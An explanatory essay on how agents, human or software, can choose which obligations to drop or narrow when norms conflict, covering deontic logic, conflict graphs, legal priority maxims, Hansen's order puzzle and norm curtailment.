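# Choosing which norms to drop when obligations conflict

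## What a conflict between norms is, and how to draw it

A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that a person, group or institution sets for an agent. An obligation requires the agent to do something or bring something about. A prohibition requires the agent to refrain, and a permission lets the agent act without committing a breach. Courts and employers issue norms, and so does anyone who accepts a promise and expects the other person to keep it. The agent may be a human being or a piece of software. Computer scientists use norms to keep order in multi-agent systems, where programs written by different people for different purposes share an environment.

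A norm conflict occurs when an agent cannot follow all the norms that apply to it. Conflicts arise sooner or later because the issuers of norms seldom consult each other. The agent must then drop at least one norm, and it needs a way to choose which.

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, found no agreement among computer scientists on what a full description of a norm should contain. Most proposals include the kind of norm (obligation, prohibition or permission), the behaviour it concerns, and the addressee. The addressee can be a named agent, a role such as "cashier", or a whole organisation, and a norm on a role binds whoever fills the role at the time. Somebody who fills two roles is therefore bound by the norms of both, which can easily conflict. Some proposals add a context in which the norm applies, conditions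 that switch it on and off, or a penalty for breaking it.

### Why the usual logic of obligation has no room for a conflict

The obvious tool for reasoning about all this is deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. It turns out to be a poor tool for describing conflicts, at least in its traditional form. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set that form out. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*". The other two notions then follow by definition: *p* is forbidden when O(not-*p*) holds, and permitted when O(not-*p*) does not hold. One of the axioms, known as D, reads

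not (O*p* and O(not-*p*)).

Under this axiom, nobody ever has both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. The axiom follows from how "obligatory" is defined in the logic. Every situation must have at least one ideal alternative, a way things could go if everything were as it should be. O*p* is true when *p* is true in every ideal alternative. If O*p* and O(not-*p*) were both true, *p* would have to be both true and false in the same ideal alternative, which is impossible.

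Deleting the axiom does not help much. The traditional system counts every logical truth as obligatory, including "if not-*p*, then if *p* then *q*", which is true whatever *q* is. A further axiom, K, says that if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Applying K to this logical truth and O(not-*p*) gives O(if *p* then *q*), and applying it again with O*p* gives O*q*. Since *q* can be anything, a person with a single pair of contradictory duties would have a duty to do everything.

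The solution is to separate the norms that various issuers have laid down from the verdict on what the agent ought to do given all of them. A list of norms may contain both "open the door" and "do not open the door" without contradiction, because only the verdict has to be consistent. Pigozzi and van der Torre complain that traditional deontic logic does not explicitly represent norms, only the obligations and permissions derivable from them in a given context. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, draw a related distinction between a norm, which is neither true nor false, and a statement that according to the norms somebody ought to leave the room, which is true or false. They judge the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because those systems ruled out conflicts, and they add that "standard deontic logic", still the label for the traditional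 system, is now a misnomer.

The moral philosopher W. D. Ross drew the same distinction earlier, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), between prima facie duties and duty proper. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise or helping somebody in distress, is a real consideration that would settle the matter if no other consideration bore on it. Duty proper is what the person ought to do given all the considerations. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise, Ross thought I should break it. He also thought the promise would still bind me in a way, so I ought to feel some compunction and make it up to my friend. His prima facie duties correspond to the list of norms and his duty proper to the verdict. He offered no procedure for getting from the duties to the verdict beyond judgement in the particular case, and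 later writers have tried to supply one.

### Direct and indirect conflicts

Some conflicts are visible from the wording of the norms alone. *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict* (Hill, 1987) uses the example of the Case of the Sheriff of Middlesex (1840), in which one authority ordered a sheriff to hand the proceeds of a sale to a creditor and another ordered him not to. This is a direct conflict, in which one norm requires and another forbids the same act by the same person. A program can find such a conflict by comparing the two norms piece by piece.

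Hill says that such clear cases are quite rare in law. Far more often the conflict is indirect, meaning that the norms concern different acts and some fact about the world makes those acts incompatible. Hill's example is a Liverpool bus driver, from a 1939 case, who had a duty to drive carefully and a duty to keep to his timetable. Suppose that the timetable allows an hour and ten minutes for the fifteen-mile route, but traffic and roadworks make it impossible to cover safely even in an hour and a quarter. The driver then has to fail at one of his duties, although the duties themselves don't contradict each other.

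In the notation of Santos and colleagues, a direct conflict is an obligation to do *p* together with a prohibition on *p*. The simplest indirect conflict is an obligation to do *q* together with a prohibition on *p*, where doing *q* entails doing *p*. Two obligations can also conflict without a prohibition, when nobody could do both in the time available.

Finding indirect conflicts, unlike direct ones, requires a description of the program's surroundings: which acts entail which, what excludes what, and who belongs to which organisation. Conflict Checker, a Java tool in the survey, works from such a description. It rewrites the norms into a common format and then looks for overlaps. The check can only be as good as the description, and where the description has a gap, the agent learns of the conflict only after it has started to act.

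### Can an unused permission conflict with anything?

One rule forbids an act and another permits it. Whether this is a conflict at all has divided legal theorists for a long time.

A common test for conflict between two norms is whether an agent can comply with both. Each norm is matched with the plain statement that comes true when the agent complies, so "Smith, open the window" is matched with "Smith opens the window". Two norms conflict if and only if their statements cannot both be true. A permission has no such statement, because nobody can obey or disobey a permission, so it cannot conflict with anything. According to Santos and colleagues, Elhag and colleagues build on this test in *On the formal analysis of normative conflicts* (2000). They use "conflict" only for an obligation against a prohibition, where the agent commits a breach whatever it does. They call a permission against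 a prohibition an inconsistency, since the agent can avoid a breach by not using the permission.

The survey cites Hill for the test, but Hill set it out in order to reject it as too narrow. He starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wanted to replace obedience with a looser notion of conformity, in which a person conforms to a permission by using it. On that reading, conforming to "killing is permitted" is logically incompatible with conforming to "killing is prohibited", so the two rules conflict. Hill likes the conclusion better than the argument. He says it is no easier to explain what it means to conform to a permission than what it would mean to obey one, and that a person can respond to a permission in two ways, only one of which creates a problem.

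Hill's own proposal replaces compliance with function as the criterion, so that two norms conflict when one interferes with the other's function. This covers more cases, including conflicts between two permissions and a bankruptcy dispute that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s. Bankruptcy law appeared to permit an insolvent company to cancel its contract with a trade union, while labour law required the company to bargain with the union in good faith. Hill calls this a collision, but he grants that a collision is always avoidable because it arises only if somebody acts on the permission. Until then, he writes, there is "only a potential collision".

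That concession makes the dispute much less important for an agent that has to choose. Hill and the defenders of the joint-compliance test agree that a permission never forces a breach on an agent willing to leave it unused. They disagree about whether to call it a "conflict" when the agent can avoid a breach in this way. The joint-compliance test is better for identifying cases in which the agent *must* give something up, while Hill's wider notion is more useful to a legislator who wants to know why a policy is failing.

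Permissions also matter to the agent because they can make exceptions to obligations. Traditional deontic logic defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so a permission and a prohibition on the same act contradict each other whether or not the agent uses the permission. Broersen and colleagues call this assumption naive and say that deontic logicians now work with finer notions, including a permission that releases the agent from an existing obligation in certain cases. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of Andy, a shop worker who must go to work every weekday but may take a day off if he has requested it in advance. Joyce does not count these two norms as a conflict, because Andy can stay at home on a day he has requested without giving anyone cause to complain.

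### Alice's five norms

Drawing the conflicts helps when there are more than two or three norms. *An Argumentation Inspired Heuristic for Resolving Normative Conflict* (Oren, Luck and colleagues, 2008) introduced a diagram for this purpose. Its example is a woman named Alice, who has five norms. Each norm has a type, an issuer (the "social context" in the paper's terms) and a goal, which is the state of affairs the norm is about.

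| | Type | Issuer | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | obligation | Bob | go to the theatre with him, as she promised |
| b | obligation | her sick mother | visit her in hospital, as she promised |
| c | obligation | her friends | cook dinner for them |
| d | obligation | her boss | write a paper |
| e | permission | a superior | delay the paper |

The next ingredient is a list of goals that exclude each other. Alice cannot be at the theatre and in the hospital at the same time. Cooking dinner does not leave her enough time to write the paper. Delaying the paper and writing it exclude each other by their meaning. Oren and colleagues add two more exclusions without a story: cooking rules out the theatre, and the hospital visit rules out the paper. (Alice apparently has time for a play and a paper but not for a hospital visit and a paper. Perhaps the hospital is a long way off.)

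To get the conflict graph, put down one point for each norm and draw a line between any two that Alice cannot both honour:

```
a (theatre) ------ b (hospital)
     |                  |
     |                  |
c (cooking) ------ d (paper) ------ e (delay)
```

The lines are a-b, a-c, b-d, c-d and d-e. Each line depends on a fact about Alice's evening or about what it means to delay something, so the wording of the promises alone doesn't show any of the conflicts. If no line joins two norms, Alice can follow both. For example, she can visit her mother and still cook, and she can go to the theatre and still write the paper.

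She needs a conflict-free set, in which no two norms share a line. She tries to honour the norms in that set and drops the others. The theatre and the paper (a, d) form one such set, and the hospital, the dinner and the permission to delay (b, c, e) form another. The drawing gives no reason to prefer either set, so an agent that wants one has to use something else, such as a ranking of the issuers or a count of the norms kept. Oren and colleagues add arrowheads to the lines to show which norm can defeat which. Joyce leaves the arrowheads off and treats every conflict as mutual, as in the drawing above.

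The dispute about permissions also bears on the line between d and e. Alice can have her superior's permission and still write the paper without breaking any norm, so the line is correct only if e stands for *using* the permission. That is what e means in the model, where the exclusion is between goals and the goal of e is that the paper waits. Joyce, on the reasoning about Andy's day off, would presumably leave the line out. Then e would have no lines, every choice would keep it, and it would play no part in releasing Alice from the paper. Both drawings are defensible, but they represent different problems, so an agent's designer should decide which one is meant before running any procedure on the graph.

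### What the model leaves out

Oren and colleagues list the simplifications in their model. Norms have no conditions or times. Fulfilling a norm does not discharge it, and the model does not distinguish acts from states. The agent has already adopted all the norms, so they need no recorded addressee. An agent that ignores a norm once will always ignore it.

The last assumption has the largest effect on the choice. Joyce also adopts it for the first part of the dissertation, and another pair of Andy's norms shows its effect. Andy must answer the phone immediately when a customer calls, and he must serve customers at the till between ten and eleven each weekday. The two norms clash only if the phone rings during that hour. A graph without times can't show this limit, and Joyce draws a line between the two norms. If Andy then drops one for good, he gives up either answering the phone at any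 hour or serving at the till, over a clash that a colleague could cover. He would lose far less by suspending the norm for that hour, or by curtailing it (narrowing the cases it covers) to exclude that hour.

The same assumption causes a problem in Alice's own example. Her superior has let her *delay* the paper, but the model cannot represent writing it later. If she acts on the permission and drops d, then under the all-or-nothing rule she never writes the paper, which is surely not what her superior intended.

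Leaving out conditions also leaves out what deontic logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force only when the agent has broken another norm. The classic example, from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, consists of four sentences. A man ought to go to the help of his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that the obvious translations of these sentences into traditional deontic logic either contradict each other or make one sentence follow from another, although in English the four are plainly consistent and independent.

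If Alice drops the theatre, she probably owes Bob a phone call, and an apology tomorrow. This is Ross's point about making it up to the friend. The conflict graph can't represent these duties, because a norm left out of the chosen set creates no further obligations. In *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, van Berkel and Straßer (2025) define a richer formal calculus that handles contrary-to-duty norms, clashes between general and specific norms, and dilemmas together. They note that most earlier systems do not model how these types of conflict interact.

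The stated defence of the simple graph is that a complex model of norms would distract from studying the method of choosing. That is reasonable for a first model, but results about the graph carry over to real agents only where norms are unconditional and permanent, or where the designer draws a new graph for each occasion and lets the agent take up the dropped norms again afterwards.

### When every pair fits and the whole does not

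The graph would have a further limit even if one put times and conditions back in, because each line shows a conflict between only two duties. An agent might have five free hours and three duties, *x*, *y* and *z*, that take two hours each. Any two of them fit, since they need four hours, but all three need six. Because no two of the duties conflict, the graph has no lines, and anyone who reads it will wrongly conclude that the agent can honour all three.

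Lines between pairs cannot represent this conflict, because the agent can keep any two of *x*, *y* and *z* but not all three. A line between *x* and *y* would stop the agent from keeping both, although it has time to, and would never require it to give up *z*. Lines between all three pairs would leave it with one duty when it has time for two. Allowing every pair means drawing no lines, which also allows all three duties together.

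The case needs a mark that joins three points at once. Mathematicians call a diagram with such marks a hypergraph. The agent lists every group of norms, of any size, that it cannot honour together but could if it dropped any one of them. A set of norms is conflict-free if it contains none of these groups in full. A line in the ordinary graph represents a group of two. The three duties form one group of three, so dropping any one of them resolves the conflict.

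Checking for conflicts among larger groups of norms can take far more computation than checking pairs. Twenty norms make 190 pairs, which a program can test quickly, but they also make 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups in all. A program can skip any set that contains a group already found to be impossible to satisfy, but the work can still grow very fast with the number of norms. This may partly explain why so few people attempt it. Santos and colleagues note that all the detection methods in their survey can detect only conflicts between two norms. This omission matters because the most likely source of larger conflicts is a shortage of time, money or attention, which is also among the most common reasons people fail to do everything they have undertaken.

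Alice happens not to have this problem, because the only three of her norms with no line between any two of them are the hospital visit, the dinner and the permission to delay the paper, and delaying the paper takes no time.

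## Settling conflicts by rank, date and specificity

Each line in Alice's conflict graph shows that two of her norms clash, but not which one should give way. A priority is a ranking that determines which of two conflicting norms prevails. It makes sense to try ranking first, since many conflicts are easy to resolve once the agent knows who issued each norm, when, and how many cases it covers.

### Three legal maxims

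Lawyers traditionally use three maxims to choose between conflicting rules. Under *lex superior*, the rule with the higher authority prevails; under *lex posterior*, the more recent rule; and under *lex specialis*, the more specific rule. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) notes that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use all three.

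Suppose a shop manager tells a cashier to sell cigarettes to anyone who can pay, but the law forbids selling them to children. The law has higher authority, so the cashier refuses to sell them to children.

Olson and colleagues illustrate the maxim about dates with a sister who said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and has just said "Help me cook these vegetables". You should help with the vegetables, because people change their minds and their latest word is usually the best evidence of what they want now. This reason does not apply when the two norms come from different people, so a stranger's request does not override your sister's just because it came later.

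The standard example of specificity comes from the philosopher John Horty, and Parent's *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026) uses it again. Etiquette forbids eating with your fingers but requires eating asparagus that way. The asparagus rule prevails when there is asparagus on the plate. If the general rule prevailed, the asparagus rule would never apply, and there would have been no point in making it.

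The sister's two instructions are an easy case because the later one is also the narrower one. The maxims can give opposite results when the narrower norm comes first. In another example from Olson and colleagues, someone says "You must help cook vegetables on Monday" and then "You cannot cook vegetables in ...". On Monday morning, the prohibition wins by date because it came later, but the obligation wins by specificity because helping to cook vegetables is only one way of cooking them.

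Another legal maxim holds that a later general law does not override an earlier special one. Olson and colleagues instead let the later general norm win. Both answers seem reasonable in their own setting. A parliament that passes a general statute has probably not checked every existing special rule, so its failure to mention one is weak evidence that it meant to repeal it. Someone who gave you a specific instruction yesterday probably remembers it, so if they give you a conflicting general one today without mentioning an exception, they probably mean to replace it.

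An agent that uses more than one maxim therefore needs a ranking of the maxims too, and that ranking may not stay fixed. In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen (2007) mentions two complications and sets them aside. An officer in the field may override her superior's command when something unexpected happens. A norm can also set the ranking, as when a religion commands people to obey the law of God before the law of man.

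### Pruning Alice's graph

Oren and colleagues rank Alice's norms mainly by who issued them. Her boss outranks Bob, her mother and her friends, and Bob outranks her friends. Bob and her mother are not ranked against each other. Alice also prefers permissions to obligations.

Before any ranking, each line in the graph stands for two arrows, one in each direction, because either norm could defeat the other. An arrow of this kind is an attack. Pruning deletes the attack by the lower-ranked norm on the higher-ranked one and leaves the attack in the other direction. Alice's graph then looks like this:

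```
a (theatre) <-----> b (hospital)
     |                  ^
     v                  |
c (cooking) <------ d (paper) <------ e (delay)
```

The theatre attacks the dinner, because Bob outranks the friends. The paper attacks the hospital visit and the dinner, because the boss outranks everybody concerned. The permission to delay attacks the paper only because Alice prefers permissions, since the "superior" who gave it does not appear in the ranking. The theatre and the hospital visit still attack each other.

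It would be a mistake to drop every norm that a higher-ranked norm attacks. Alice would drop the hospital visit because of the paper, and then drop the paper because of the permission. She would have given up visiting her mother for an obligation she isn't going to meet. Bob would get his evening at the theatre by default, though nothing ranks him above her mother.

To avoid this, Alice has to settle the conflicts in the right order. Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, use a suitable procedure, which they take from Dung's theory of argumentation. They apply it to arguments for and against obligations, but it works equally well on Alice's graph:

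1. Keep every norm that nothing attacks.
2. Drop the norms that those norms attack, and delete the dropped norms' own attacks.
3. Repeat until a round changes nothing.

Only the permission has no attacker at the start, so Alice keeps it and drops the paper. This removes the paper's attacks on the hospital visit and the dinner. The theatre and the hospital visit still attack each other, and the dinner depends on the outcome because the theatre would defeat it. The procedure stops there, with one norm kept, one dropped and three undecided. Alice needs another method to decide those three, such as counting how many norms each option would keep.

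Even this modest result depends on the preference for permissions. Without it, the obligation to write the paper and the permission would attack each other, every norm in the graph would have an attacker, and the procedure would settle nothing. The preference is also crude, because if it took precedence over the ranking of issuers, Bob could excuse Alice from writing her boss's paper. Ranking the superior above the boss would produce the same arrow for a better reason.

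### The order puzzle

Alice's norms have no conditions. Ranking gets much harder when norms are conditional, because obeying one can satisfy the condition of another.

In Hansen's main example, you go to a party. Your mother has said that if you drink anything, you must not drive. Your best friend has said that if you go to the party, you must drive. An acquaintance has said that if you go, you must have a drink with him. Your mother ranks above your friend, and your friend ranks above the acquaintance.

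Hansen thinks it is clear that you must drive and refuse the drink. This satisfies the two people who matter most. It is difficult to find a general procedure that gives this answer, a problem known as the order puzzle.

For norms without conditions, Hansen is satisfied with a procedure that Gerhard Brewka published in 1989. It goes through the norms from highest-ranked to lowest, accepting each one that can be honoured together with all those already accepted and skipping the rest. If the ranking leaves some norms unordered, the procedure is run once for every way of completing the order.

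This procedure can also handle conflicts that need three norms, which a graph of pairs misses. In one of Hansen's examples, your mother wants you to buy cucumbers or spinach, your father wants no cucumbers and your sister wants no spinach. You could satisfy any two of them but not all three. Your father ranks below the other two, so you buy cucumbers. (Hansen's formula gives this answer, though his gloss on it has the vegetables the wrong way round.)

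Hansen then considers several attempts to extend Brewka's procedure to conditional norms. The simplest, which he calls *naive*, applies the procedure only to norms whose conditions already hold. At the party you have not drunk anything yet, so your mother's norm is left out. The other two norms are compatible, and you end up drinking and driving.

The *stepwise* procedure also counts a condition as fulfilled if obeying the norms accepted so far would fulfil it. But it considers your mother's norm first, when nothing has triggered it, and never returns to it. The *reconsidering* procedure returns to the top of the list after each addition. It accepts the driving first and the drink second. The drink triggers your mother's norm, but that norm can no longer be accepted because you have already accepted the driving. Both procedures again have you drinking and driving, against the wishes of your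 mother, who matters most.

The *fixpoint* procedure starts with a candidate set of norms and finds every norm that would apply if you obeyed the whole set. It then runs Brewka's procedure on those norms, and the candidate passes if the result is the same set. In the party example, the only set that passes consists of your mother's norm and the acquaintance's. You therefore drink and do not drive, letting your best friend down for the sake of an acquaintance.

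A second example shows more differences between the procedures. Somebody wants you to go out, somebody wants you to wear a scarf if you go out, and your friends don't want you to wear a scarf at all. The table gives the outcomes for three rankings of these norms, and for the party example.

| Norms, highest rank first | Naive | Stepwise | Reconsidering | Fixpoint | Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
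| mother; friend; acquaintance | drink and drive | drink and drive | drink and drive | drink, don't drive | drive, don't drink |
| go out; scarf if out; no scarf | out, no scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf |
| scarf if out; go out; no scarf | out, no scarf | out, no scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf |
| scarf if out; no scarf; go out | out, no scarf | out, no scarf | out, no scarf | out, scarf | stay in, no scarf |

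In the last row, you can satisfy the two highest norms by staying at home without a scarf. The fixpoint procedure instead breaks the second norm to satisfy the third. If nobody had asked you to go out, the procedure would have required you to respect your friends' wish about the scarf. Hansen finds it hard to explain why adding a norm at the bottom of the list should release you from one higher up.

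The fixpoint procedure can also fail to give any answer. Suppose the doctor's order to wear a scarf if you go out ranks highest, your friends' request to go out *without* a scarf comes next, and your aunt's request for a letter comes last. No set passes the test, so the procedure gives no answer even about the unrelated letter.

Hansen's own proposal is a small change to Brewka's procedure. It still works down the list, but accepts a norm if you could avoid breaking both it and all the norms accepted so far. You do not break a conditional norm if its condition is false. Formally, the procedure replaces "if A, do B" with the plain statement "either A is false or B is true", and accepts the norm if this statement is consistent with the facts and with the statements for the norms already accepted.

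At the party, your mother's norm becomes "either you don't drink or you don't drive", and you accept it. You also accept your friend's norm, since you can drive and stay sober. You drop the acquaintance's norm because following it would mean breaking one of those two. The same test gives a sensible answer in every row of the table, including the case of your aunt, where you write to her.

### Corporal O'Reilly's window

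Horty, however, defended the fixpoint verdict on the party with a case of the same structure. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers. A Colonel has ordered him to open the window whenever the heat is on, a Major to keep the window closed during the winter, and a Captain to turn the heat on during the winter.

Horty thinks that O'Reilly should turn on the heat and open the window. He supposes that the army excuses disobeying an order only if obeying it would involve disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. O'Reilly has this excuse for disobeying the Major, because with the heat on, he cannot obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel.

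Hansen replies that this is true only after O'Reilly has turned on the heat. Before that, he can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heat off. Only the Captain's order really involves disobeying a superior, so it is the only one O'Reilly has an excuse to ignore. Hansen adds the case of a pacifist who must fight if a man attacks him. You ask the pacifist to provoke the man. The pacifist could say afterwards that self-defence took priority over his ideals, but Hansen thinks he would still feel guilty, and rightly, for provoking the attack.

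Hansen's argument seems stronger. If O'Reilly turns on the heat, he has to defy the Colonel or the Major, but if he leaves it off, he defies only the Captain. Horty's standard lets an agent excuse disobedience by pointing to a situation the agent created. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since under both procedures O'Reilly should open the window if somebody else has already turned on the heat.

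Hansen concedes that the puzzle may come from a poor translation of what people meant. Perhaps your mother meant "don't drink and drive". That norm has no condition, so it applies before you start drinking, and every procedure in the table then gives the right answer for the party. Hansen suggests asking whether preventing the condition would count as doing what the speaker asked, as staying sober presumably would for your mother.

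But one can't translate every conditional norm this way. If the police stop you, you must show your driving licence, but it does not follow that somebody without a licence has a duty to avoid being stopped. Hansen therefore uses the "either A is false or B is true" reading only to test which norms an agent can obey together, not to derive new duties.

### Is specificity a red herring?

Hansen's procedure takes the ranking as given. Olson and colleagues try to explain where the usual resolutions come from and conclude that *lex specialis* is not needed.

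Their calculus relies on a principle from traditional deontic logic called inheritance. If doing one thing entails doing another, then an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second. Somebody who must help cook must therefore cook. Prohibitions carry over in the other direction, from the general act to the specific one, so somebody who must not cook must not cook vegetables. But if somebody must cook, it does not follow that they must cook vegetables, since any kind of cooking will do.

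The calculus takes a series of dated statements by one speaker and derives what the speaker now wants. All its inferences are provisional. A contradictory statement about the relevant acts and circumstances can defeat an inference if the speaker made that statement at the same time as the original one or later.

Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about pairs of norms. Five concern pairs that look like conflicts but are compatible. For example, "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" seem to clash on Monday morning, and *lex specialis* would favour the narrower prohibition. The prohibition does hold, whichever statement came first, but it does not need to override the duty to cook, because you can cook something else. They call *lex specialis* a red herring because, on their account, the specific norm seems to win only where the two norms never conflicted.

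The proofs support this only in part. They show that specificity is credited with resolving some conflicts that do not exist, at least when the kitchen contains something besides vegetables. In the other seven theorems the norms do conflict, and the later one always wins. This follows from the axioms, which never allow an earlier statement to defeat a later one. Specificity would be tested when an old narrow norm conflicts with a new broad one, as with the instruction to help with the vegetables on Monday. In such cases the calculus follows the date, but the theorems contain no argument for doing so.

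Olson and colleagues also concentrate on norms about narrower *acts*, whereas the asparagus rule concerns the same act as the general rule, eating with your fingers, in narrower *circumstances*. If a book of etiquette lays down both rules on the same date, then under the axioms each rule blocks the other for asparagus, and no verdict follows. If the asparagus rule came out a year earlier than the general one, the calculus would forbid you to eat asparagus with your fingers. Most people would say that asparagus is an exception in both cases, because the asparagus rule is more specific.

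Inheritance is also open to doubt. Hansen mentions that, by inheritance, "you ought to put on your parachute and jump" yields "you ought to jump", which is poor advice for somebody without a parachute. Logicians usually consider such results harmless. Olson and colleagues make their conclusion about *lex specialis* conditional on finding inheritance plausible.

The calculus is better suited to following one person's changing instructions than to interpreting a legal code. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) uses it in a program that plans its actions around norms that users state and revise in ordinary language. To learn a whole population's norms, Olson uses a separate theory that treats what people say as evidence and allows for ambiguity and unreliable speakers.

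### Exceptions that leave the rule standing

Traditional deontic logic can also turn an exception to a rule into something prohibited. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers, but ought to if you are served asparagus. Then you don't eat with your fingers in any ideal situation, but you do in the best situations where you are served asparagus. No ideal situation therefore includes being served asparagus, and it follows that you ought not to be served any. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

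Delgrande's 2020 method avoids this conclusion, but according to Parent it has a serious drawback. The general rule against eating with your fingers disappears, even for people who are eating something else. Logicians call this the drowning effect. It matters for a program that checks whether people follow the rules, because eating soup with your fingers would no longer be a violation.

Parent ranks situations twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are. One judges an obligation only by the most normal situations in which its condition holds. Asparagus is unusual, so it doesn't affect the general rule against eating with your fingers. Eating asparagus with your fingers does not count as breaking that rule, so a dinner with asparagus is no worse than any other dinner. The rule that you should put your napkin on your lap applies with or without asparagus, because nothing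 overrides it. The method requires somebody to specify in advance that asparagus is unusual.

Parent also gives an exact definition of when one obligation overrides another. It has three parts:

- The agent cannot do what both obligations demand, given the fixed facts.
- The condition of the overriding obligation is strictly narrower, so that whenever it holds the other condition holds too, but not the other way round.
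- The agent could do what the general obligation demands even when the narrower condition holds.

The last part excludes contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the second half of "Do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently". The second half has a narrower condition than the first, but it doesn't permit gentle killing. The asparagus rule passes the test because you could eat asparagus with a fork.

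Parent builds specificity into the logic, while Hansen leaves it out on purpose. In a standard test case, you must not kill a certain man, you must not offer him a cigarette, and if you do kill him, you must offer him a cigarette first. Prakken and Sergot, who proposed the case, think the killer should offer the cigarette because that norm is more specific. Hansen's procedure gives this result only if somebody ranks the conditional norm above the general ban on offering the man a cigarette. Hansen does not regard this as a defect. He argues that the priority of specific norms (*lex specialis*) does not hold for every collection of norms, particularly when they come from different sources, and that where it does hold, one can write it into the ranking.

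This seems right for an agent whose norms come from several issuers. The main reason to prefer the specific norm is that its author presumably meant it as an exception, and that presumption holds only if the same author, or authors working together, issued both norms. A shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying "dogs welcome on Tuesdays" has not made an exception to the city's ban on dogs in shops. Parent's definition fits a single rule book much better.

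### Where ranking runs out

Some conflicts remain unsettled under all of these methods, such as the one between Alice's promises to Bob and to her mother. For unranked norms, Hansen finds every acceptable set of norms and treats as obligatory only what all the sets require. If we consider only these two promises, Alice has no obligation to go to the theatre and none to visit the hospital, but she must do one or the other.

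Beirlaen and Straßer's basic framework is more cautious. When two unranked obligations clash, it upholds neither. Alice does not even have a duty to keep one promise or the other, because any argument for "theatre or hospital" has to rely on one of the two contested obligations. Both approaches preserve obligations unrelated to the conflict. But Hansen's answer is better for Alice, because if she stays at home all evening she breaks two promises when she could have broken one, and somebody could surely object to that.

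Hansen's procedure treats norms of equal rank like unranked norms, although the two cases differ. If Alice ranked Bob and her mother exactly equally, a small extra consideration, such as Bob having already paid for the tickets, would settle the conflict. More likely she has no common scale for the two promises, and then the tickets may not help. Norms from institutions with no authority over each other, such as an employer and a church, raise the same problem. An agent can toss a coin between equals without much regret, but doing so between incomparable sources only hides its lack of a ranking. Olson and colleagues leave combining norms from different people and institutions to future work.

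A ranking of issuers also ignores how much is at stake. Alice's boss outranks her mother whether the boss wants an important paper or a trivial memo. A ranking cannot add norms together either. Oren and colleagues ask whether two promises to friends might matter more than one promise to the boss, and an agent would need numerical weights to answer that question.

Finally, a ranking can go round in a circle. Nobody would rank three officers in this way on purpose, but it can happen when an agent combines the maxims. Imagine a warehouse worker who belongs to the loading crew and is also a first-aider. Three norms apply to her at three o'clock on Friday:

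- Head office requires all warehouse staff to attend a safety talk.
- The branch manager requires all first-aiders in the branch, some of whom work in other departments, to attend a meeting.
- The shift supervisor requires the loading crew to unload a lorry.

She prefers the narrower of two norms, or the one from the higher authority if neither is narrower. The lorry norm overrides the talk norm because the loading crew is only part of the warehouse staff. The talk norm overrides the meeting norm because head office outranks the manager and neither group includes the other. The meeting norm overrides the lorry norm because the manager outranks the supervisor, so each norm is overridden by one of the others.

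None of the methods above can break this circle. Hansen assumes that the ranking contains no circles, because his procedure must start from a highest norm. Beirlaen and Straßer's procedure cannot start either, because every norm has an attacker. Oren and colleagues list loops with an odd number of norms as an unsolved problem for one of their methods.

The worker could settle the conflict by always putting authority first, which would send her to the safety talk. But then the supervisor could never make an exception to a head-office rule, even one that head office would have welcomed.

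## Narrowing or suspending a norm instead of dropping it

A ranking settles which of two norms prevails, but not how much of the losing norm the agent has to give up. Often it is only a small part. Suppose a shop forbids its staff to leave the shop floor between 09:00 and 17:00, and a health rule requires Andy, an employee, to be off the floor for lunch from 12:00 to 13:00. The health rule prevails. If Andy then drops the shop's rule altogether, he also gives up his duty to stay on the floor for the other seven hours, when the two rules don't conflict.

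He could instead narrow the shop's rule so that it no longer covers his lunch hour, or suspend it from noon until one.

### Cutting out the overlap

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, turned curtailment into a program. Each norm in their system has a type, an agent and role that it binds, an act, and three dates: when the issuer declared it, when it takes effect and when it expires. The description of the act can contain variables, such as a place or a time of day, and constraints limit the values of those variables. Leaving out roles and dates, Andy's two norms look like this:

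| | Type | Act | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's rule | prohibition | *A* is off the floor at time *T* | 09:00 ≤ *T* < 17:00 |
| Health rule | obligation | *B* is off the floor at time *U* | *B* = Andy, *U* ≥ 12:00, *U* < 13:00 |

The program then takes three steps.

1. **Match the norms.** It looks for values of the variables under which both norms govern the same act by the same agent. Logicians call this unification. Here *A* and *B* must be the same person, and *T* and *U* the same time. If one rule were about leaving the floor and the other about smoking, no values would match them, and the program would find no direct conflict.
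2. **Compute the overlap.** It puts the constraints of both norms together and checks whether any values satisfy them all. It also checks that the two norms are in force during the same period. The overlap here is Andy, from 12:00 to 13:00.
3. **Restrict the losing norm.** It makes one copy of the losing norm for each constraint of the winning norm, and adds the opposite of that constraint to the copy.

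The health rule has three constraints, so the shop's rule becomes three prohibitions:

- Nobody except Andy may leave the floor between 09:00 and 17:00, with no change to the rule for Andy's colleagues.
- Nobody at all may leave between 09:00 and 12:00.
- Nobody at all may leave between 13:00 and 17:00.

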